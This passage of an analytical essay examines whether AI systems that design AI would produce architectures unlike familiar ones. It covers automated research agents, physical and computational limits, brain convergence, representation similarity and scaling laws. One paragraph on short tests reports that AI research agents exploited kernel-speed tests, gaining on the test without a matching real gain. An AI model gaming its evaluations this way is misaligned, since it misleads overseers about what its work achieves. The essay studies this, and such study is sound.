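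The most important changes were to how the agent searched and what it remembered. The original agent always continued from its highest-scoring program. The new one chooses among five strategies with a method from the theory of gambling machines, which gives each strategy the score

average result + c√(ln N / n)

Here N is the total number of trials, n is the number for that strategy and c is a constant. Suppose c is 0.1 and N is 55. A strategy that averages 0.70 over 50 trials scores 0.73, and one that averages 0.65 over five trials scores 0.74, so the agent tries the less-tested strategy next. AIDE² adopted a version of this method that dates from 2002. Liu and colleagues, who are human researchers, chose a closely related method to decide which of their agents should work next.

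Srikanth and colleagues nevertheless call the discovered agents complex and difficult to interpret, and do not know which parts produce the gains. One added rule was meant to stop the agent from picking programs that scored well by luck, but on the test runs it never changed which program the agent picked. A specialist can recognize each piece of such an agent without knowing why the whole works better.

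Researchers have tested in both systems whether an improved agent is also better at making improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine did better than a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so its improved agents seem to have been better designers too. But the original agent was deliberately basic. In the main run of AIDE², the outer agent was the one Weco's engineers had built, and it never changed. Srikanth and colleagues then put a discovered agent in its place and compared the two over three runs each. The average final scores were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the human-built one, with too much variation to say which was better. These results don't establish that improving an already strong agent makes further improvement easier.

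| System | What it changed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Kernels, chip circuits, scheduling; much of a gradient-based search in mathematics | Components; in one case a training recipe |
| ASI-Arch | The attention layer | Component |
| The team of sixteen agents | The memory inside an attention layer | Component |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Tools and workflow around a frozen model | Surrounding software |
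| AIDE² | Search strategy, memory and prompts around fixed models | Surrounding software |

None of these systems changed the paradigm, but they had little or no opportunity to in their experiments. ASI-Arch could write any code for the attention layer, but it tested every candidate inside a network that learned by gradient descent. The familiar results, like those of the earlier searches, are therefore only weak evidence against premise 5.

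### Research without a ready-made test

In all these experiments, people chose the problem and supplied the test. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), had agents do more of the research themselves. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of the questions ended similarly.

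Two cases are a small sample, and researchers may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. But the result fits the rest of the evidence on premise 1. Language-model agents can already match or beat some human designs when an automatic test measures which design is better. They are much less reliable when they must decide for themselves what counts as a good answer.

In their survey of self-improvement, Chen and colleagues also find that systems improve more when the signals guiding them are stronger. They rank formal proof checkers as the strongest signal and a model's opinion of its own work as the weakest. They add that a good check does not determine which ideas are worth checking.

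The companies' own figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 relies on ratings by the company's own models. If that share of the work took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would go

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. The estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's finding that there has been no sustained twofold acceleration. The company has also said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it adopted in May 2026, a figure that Chen and colleagues repeat but do not treat as evidence. Much of that code may carry out ideas that people had.

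OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. Neither company's figures show what proportion of the ideas for new designs came from AI.

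### What short tests reward

Selection by quick tests favours refinements, partly because researchers have to guard against errors and cheating. ASI-Arch discarded any design whose training error fell more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because such a large gain usually means that the words to be predicted have leaked into the network's input. The rule would also have discarded a real gain of that size. ASI-Arch stopped any run that was more than twice as slow as DeltaNet, and Liu and colleagues required each design to train in less than 1.2 times the time of their starting point. Both limits would have excluded a new kind of network that ran badly on present chips.

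ASI-Arch also had a language model judge each design for qualities such as novelty and elegance, and this judgment made up a third of the design's score. The judge gave marks from 1 to 10, and Xu and colleagues had set Gated DeltaNet, which people designed, at 10. An unusual design could therefore gain marks for novelty, but it could not get a higher mark than Gated DeltaNet.

Small networks are another source of bias, since some designs show their advantages only at large scale. Suppose that a new design with 20 million weights needs twice as much computation as a familiar one for the same result, and that the ratio falls by 10% each time the network doubles in size. After n doublings, the ratio is

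2 × 0.9ⁿ

In this example with invented numbers, the new design needs 1.30 times as much computation as the familiar one at 340 million weights and 1.06 times as much at 1.3 billion, so it would lose at every stage of a search like ASI-Arch. At a trillion weights, it would need only 39% as much. The transformer's advantage over older networks also grew with scale.

A design's gains on the tests used to find it can shrink on better tests. The final design from Liu and colleagues scored 21 points higher than its starting point on the quick retrieval test that guided the search. It was 4 points ahead on the full retrieval tests, and the lead was 0.4 points at 1.3 billion weights. The tests measure retrieval differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the quick test greatly overstated the gain.

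The choice of test also affects which design wins. Liu and colleagues ran a separate search that rewarded only text prediction, and it found a network that was much better on one of the two prediction tests but worse at retrieval and common-sense questions. AI research agents also learn to exploit tests. In 55% of 38 trials of writing faster kernels, the first agent in the AIDE² run gained speed on the test without a matching gain in real use. The rate fell to 32% for the final agent, although the outer loop had never rewarded a lower rate.

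A search can reduce the bias towards quick gains by keeping some designs that score poorly, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. It can also use larger networks and longer tests, but each trial then takes more computing power. The full ASI-Arch project used about 20,000 hours of processor time, half of it on the smallest networks. A company with far more computing power could give an unfamiliar design a longer trial, but it could not use a quick test to choose which one.

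The best evidence may also be missing from the public record. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders know only what the leading companies publish about their work on self-improvement, and that this affects the most advanced work most. Google DeepMind's two announcements, for example, list successes but not the number of failed attempts to improve Gemini. A company would have especially strong reason to keep secret a machine-made architecture that gave it a large advantage. Companies also seldom describe the full design of their leading models, so a model already in use could contain a component of this kind without outside specialists knowing. Published research is a better guide to what AI systems can do with a modest budget and a clear test than to the most unusual designs they have produced.

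## Whether physical and computational limits make good designs alike

People chose what the searches so far could find, so critics of premise 5 need a general reason to expect familiar designs. Their main reason is convergent design. If physics, mathematics and the tasks allow only a few good ways to build a thinking machine, a smarter designer would find them, and they might resemble the designs people already have. Good reasoned along these lines when he expected machines to store meanings as economically as brains do, and so did Omohundro when he argued that self-improving systems converge on one pattern of choice.

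Even if physical and computational limits leave few good designs, people will recognize those designs only if they already know the family they belong to. Suppose 1,000 designs can do an easy task and 100 of them are familiar. A harder task might leave only ten that work. Independent designers would then agree with one another much more often, but all ten designs could come from the 900 that nobody has seen. The limits favour familiar designs only if those designs already perform close to the best the limits allow.

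### The energy cost of erasing and moving data

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always releases heat. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and the lost distinction has to pass into the surroundings. At temperature T, the least heat this can release is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. At 300 kelvin, or about 27°C, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. The limit applies to any machine that erases information, whoever designs it.

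Present chips are far from the physical limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects typical energy costs for CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips.

| Event | Energy in joules | Multiple of Landauer's limit for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| One arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | About 50 million |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | About 200 million |
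| Fetching one bit from the main memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² | About 1.7 billion |

The first comparison overstates the gap, since one operation erases many bits. Nvidia's H100, one of the leading AI chips of 2023, has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. If each of those transistors erased one bit per operation, Landauer's minimum for the operation would be about 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. The chip actually uses about 350 times that much energy. If efficiency has kept doubling every 2.7 years, its rate since 2000, the chips of 2026 have narrowed these gaps by only a factor of about two.

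Conventional chips will meet other limits first, because transistors need extra energy to hold a bit reliably and wires need energy to carry it. Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS chips could become about 200 times as efficient as those of 2023, but they claim only that this figure is accurate to within a factor of ten. At the same rate of doubling, a 200-fold improvement would take about 21 years.

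The energy needed to move data already influences design. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory takes about 80 × 10⁻¹² joules, as much as 500 arithmetic operations. Designers therefore want to use each number many times per fetch. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations on 2n² numbers, so each number can be used in about n operations. When n is 1,000, the arithmetic done with a number takes more energy than fetching it.

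This is a good reason to expect successors on such chips to rely on large matrix multiplications, as today's networks do. But transformers, convolutional networks and many other designs consist mostly of matrix multiplications, and an unfamiliar design could too. A designer that could also change the hardware might store each number next to the circuit that uses it, which would change how much time and energy each operation takes.

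Approaching Landauer's limit could make designs less familiar. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), the only way around the limit is to compute reversibly, so that the inputs of every step can be worked out from its outputs. An ordinary AND gate is not reversible, because an output of 0 could come from three pairs of inputs. Replacing the pair (a, b) with (a, a + b) is reversible, because subtraction recovers b. A program written this way cannot simply overwrite old results, so programmers would have to rethink many standard methods. Ho and colleagues leave reversible chips out of their estimate because such chips would require a substantial redesign. But specialists have studied reversible computing for decades and would probably recognize a design that used it.

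### What lower bounds rule out

A lower bound in computer science is a proof that no method of a certain kind can solve a problem in fewer than some number of steps. Sorting is the standard example. A list of n items can arrive in n! different orders, and c yes-or-no comparisons can tell apart at most 2ᶜ of them, so sorting by comparison needs

c ≥ log₂(n!)

Any method that sorts 1,000 items by comparing pairs needs at least about 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which sorts two halves and then combines them, never needs more than 8,977, about 5% above the minimum. Bubble sort, which repeatedly compares neighbours and swaps those that are out of order, can need 499,500. A designer who must stay within about 5% of the minimum has far fewer methods to choose from than one who can use 59 times the minimum.

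A new idea can also avoid a bound. Radix sort groups numbers by their digits without comparing them with each other, so the bound on comparison sorting does not apply to it. For matrix multiplication, the operation AI uses most, nobody knows how far the best known method is from the minimum. Any method must read all n² entries of each n-by-n matrix. The textbook method takes about n³ steps, and the fastest method known in theory takes about n^2.37.

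Memory size limits how much arbitrary text an AI architecture can repeat exactly. A memory of b bits has only 2ᵇ possible states, but there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. If n is greater than b, at least two strings must leave the memory in the same state, so no system can repeat both correctly. Designs with a fixed-size memory, such as DeltaNet and Mamba, must therefore lose part of a long enough random text. A transformer avoids this by storing keys and values for every position. Any successor that can repeat arbitrary text will also need a memory that grows with the text. People can predict that growth with confidence, but not whether the memory will hold keys and values or something nobody has thought of.

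The efficiency of calculating gradients is a stronger reason to expect that parts of deep learning will survive. Measuring how each of a trillion weights affects the error by changing them slightly, one at a time, would take a trillion runs of the network. Back-propagation calculates all of these effects with roughly the computation of three runs. Any designer whose system has a great many adjustable numbers, and an error that varies smoothly with them, therefore has a strong reason to use gradients. AutoML-Zero's search arrived at gradient-like updates by combining elementary operations, though its set-up favoured them. This reason does not apply if the successor stores its knowledge in another form, such as short programs, where a small change may have a large effect.

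### Two architectures that turn out to be one

Designs that look different can also perform the same calculation. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, showed this for some forms of attention and some state-space models, the family that includes Mamba. A state-space model reads a text in order and keeps a running summary h. In a simple version, with input x and output y at step t,

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ

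yₜ = cₜ·hₜ

Here aₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the old summary survives, while bₜ and cₜ are lists of numbers that depend on the text. Substituting the first line into itself again and again, back to the start of the text, gives

yₜ = Σⱼ (cₜ·bⱼ)(aₜaₜ₋₁ … aⱼ₊₁)xⱼ

where the sum runs over every position j up to t. This is a form of attention. The query is cₜ, the key is bⱼ and the value is xⱼ, and the product of the a's makes older positions fade. Calculating the output step by step is much cheaper for a long text than comparing every pair of positions, but the results are identical.

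A machine-made design might look unfamiliar until someone works through the algebra, as Lion's momentum rule did. Some designs that look new could then belong to families specialists already know, which would leave fewer designs outside those families.

However, the equivalence doesn't cover the standard transformer, which uses the exponential weighting called softmax. Dao and Gu drop that step and say in a footnote that their result concerns only "certain flavors of attention". The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) adds that the equivalence is algebraic and doesn't guarantee anything about performance on particular tasks.

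Some of the resemblance also comes from the hardware. The original Mamba could not use the matrix-multiplication units on AI chips. Dao and Gu simplified it so that it could, which made its core layer two to eight times as fast but slightly less flexible. They were adapting the design to chips that suited transformers, and other chips might have led to a different design.

### Bird brains and mammal brains

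Birds and mammals provide something closer to a repeated experiment. According to the review *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, their last common ancestor lived about 324 million years ago, and the two groups have since developed very different forebrains. Crows and parrots, whose brains weigh 25 grams or less, still do about as well on cognitive tests as chimpanzees, whose brains weigh around 400 grams.

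In mammals, much of the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, forms a layered cortex, while in birds it consists largely of clusters of cells. Several studies published in *Science* in February 2025 compared these structures. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues traced sensory circuits in chickens, geckos and mice. The circuits do similar work, but their neurons form at different times and in different regions of the developing brain, which suggests that birds and mammals evolved the circuits separately. Bastienne Zaremba, Henrik Kaessmann and colleagues compared neuron types and found that birds share most of their inhibitory types, which quieten other neurons, with mammals and reptiles. The excitatory types outside the hippocampal region, however, had diverged. A later study of the bird visual system, *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between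 the E and the MVL*, describes the evidence in the same way.

The likeness between bird and mammal brains is clearest in how their circuits respond. A region of the barn owl's forebrain responds to the orientation of edges and to differences between the two eyes' views, as *Multimodality in the Collicular Pathway* notes, and so does the primary visual cortex of mammals. Some of the anatomy is also similar. *Conscious birds* describes how imaging with polarized light revealed layers, columns and repeated circuits in the bird pallium, where anatomists had seen only clusters. This arrangement exists only in the sensory areas, so birds apparently do much of their more complex thinking without it.

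Both lineages also inherited neurons, many cell types and a pallium from their common ancestor, though biologists still disagree about which parts of the pallium correspond, according to *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*. The comparison is therefore good evidence that similar problems can produce similar circuits from the same materials, but much weaker evidence about what a designer would do with other materials.

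Biologists have long argued about how far such convergence goes. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould discussed the fossils of Canada's Burgess Shale, which include many strange animals from about half a billion years ago. He thought chance had largely decided which lineages survived, so if the history of life started again, it would take a very different course and almost certainly not lead to humans. Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the same fossils, replied in *Life's Solution* (2003) with a long list of features that evolved more than once. He concluded that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable.

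Both could be right, because Gould was mostly concerned with particular lineages and Conway Morris with abilities and general forms. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a lens and a retina, since a lens is one of the few ways to form a sharp image. But an octopus's light-sensitive cells face the light, while ours face away from it, so our nerve fibres run in front of those cells and leave a blind spot where they exit through the retina. Insects are subject to the same physics but have compound eyes made of many small units.

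A list of convergences is also incomplete evidence, because it leaves out the lineages that found a different solution or none. In Lenski's experiment, where biologists could count those lineages too, only one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to eat citrate.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers called a representation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the representations in different networks grow more alike as the networks become more capable, because all of them approach the same statistical model of the world.

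To compare a vision model with a language model, they used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture they found the ten others whose representations were closest in the vision model, and for its caption the ten closest in the language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

score = (neighbours in both lists) / 10

Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 counts as strong agreement. They also compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that succeeded at more tasks were more alike.

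Their main explanation is that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. They also give a proof for an idealized world in which every event has exactly one picture and one caption. Certain networks that learn which observations occur close together come to measure the similarity of a and b as

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. Because pictures and captions match one to one, these probabilities are the same for both, and the two networks learn the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of what a picture contains, and Huh and colleagues accept that the proof does not strictly apply to them.

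Later tests have weakened the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some measures of similarity rise just because networks have longer representations or more layers to compare. They estimated this effect by shuffling the captions so they no longer matched their pictures, and counted only similarity well above that level. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure of overall geometry, but stayed at about 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour score. The networks thus increasingly agree on which items are close together, but there is little sign that they agree on the distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues in reply that the correction can remove the global trend when applied to the best match among many pairs of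 layers, so global convergence remains an open question.

The agreement on neighbours turned out to be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million items. In a small collection, a vision model and a language model may both pair a car with another car because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model may choose a car in the same pose and the language model a car of the same make. The score for one vision-language pair fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of vision models or of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement held steady only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection. Recent language models that did better on reasoning tests were no longer more similar to vision models.

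Some of the similarity may not come from learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights scored 0.864 on a measure of similarity in overall geometry, compared with 0.612 for trained models. The random models had learned nothing about the world, so their similarity must come from their shared architecture or from the measure. Gröger and colleagues' finding about longer representations suggests that the measure could explain part of this similarity.

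Even perfect agreement between representations would be only indirect evidence against premise 5, which concerns a system's architecture and how it learns. If many architectures learn the same representations, a designer has no reason on that basis to prefer a familiar architecture. Networks can also behave alike while differing inside. In 2025 Akarsh Kumar, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues compared networks that produce the same image. People had evolved some of them on a website by repeatedly choosing the images they liked, and the others were trained by gradient descent. The evolved networks divided the work among their parts in a much more orderly way.

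### How much architecture affects scaling

If every sensible architecture improved in much the same way as developers made it larger, a designer would gain little by looking for a strange one. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue for something close to this. In their account, the error of a large language model follows

L = c₁/D^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀

where D is the amount of training text, m is the width of the network, ℓ is the number of layers and L₀ is the error that no model can avoid. They think that architecture and data change the coefficients c but not the exponents, which depend on general features such as the use of softmax.

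If developers balance the three terms, the avoidable error falls in proportion to C^(−1/6), where C is the training computation. Halving it then takes 2⁶, or 64, times as much computation. An architecture that lowers the overall coefficient by 10% is worth

(1/0.9)⁶ ≈ 1.9

times as much computation at every scale. Such an architecture would be well worth having, but its advantage would never grow. A design with an exponent of −1/5 would need only 32 times as much computation to halve the error, and its advantage would keep growing.

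Liu and Gore tested the formula on three series of transformer models, so the fit shows at most that details within that one family matter little. They call their view a hypothesis and mention preliminary evidence that other sets of exponents exist. They also disagree with earlier work such as *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), in which changing the input data strongly affected the exponent. They suggest the two accounts may describe different stages of training.

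Comparisons between families suggest a larger role for architecture. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues tested ten architectures and found that the best one could change with scale. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) reports systematic differences between transformers and convolutional networks on artificial languages. A survey, *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), concludes that the standard transformer scales better than the alternatives, even where others do better at a particular size. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with computing power also supports a larger role for architecture, because a better coefficient alone would have given a constant advantage.

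It is therefore plausible that scaling doesn't depend on architecture among variants of the transformer, but doubtful that this holds for other architectures. If it held for all neural networks, it would count mainly against premise 2, that much better designs exist, and only for neural networks. It would also give a designer seeking large gains a reason to look beyond neural networks.

### How much agreement among relatives is worth

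Today's models resemble one another partly because their developers read the same papers, copy successful designs, train on overlapping data and buy similar chips. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preferences may have steered models towards human-like representations. They also mention the "hardware lottery", computer scientist Sara Hooker's term for when an idea can succeed because it suits the available machines.

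A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters. If n observations have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they tell us as much about an average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent observations. With 78 models and a correlation of 0.5, which is only an illustration, the result is about 2. Another thousand models of the same kind would add almost nothing.

The same caution applies to AI systems that design AI, because they learned from the same papers. One that proposes a transformer may have found one of the few good designs, or it may be repeating what it read. A better test would train an AI designer on mathematics and physics but no work on neural networks, then have it design learning systems for several kinds of hardware. Arriving at layered networks and gradient descent on all of them would be strong evidence of convergence. If it did so only on chips made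 for multiplying large matrices, the similarity would more likely be due to the chips.
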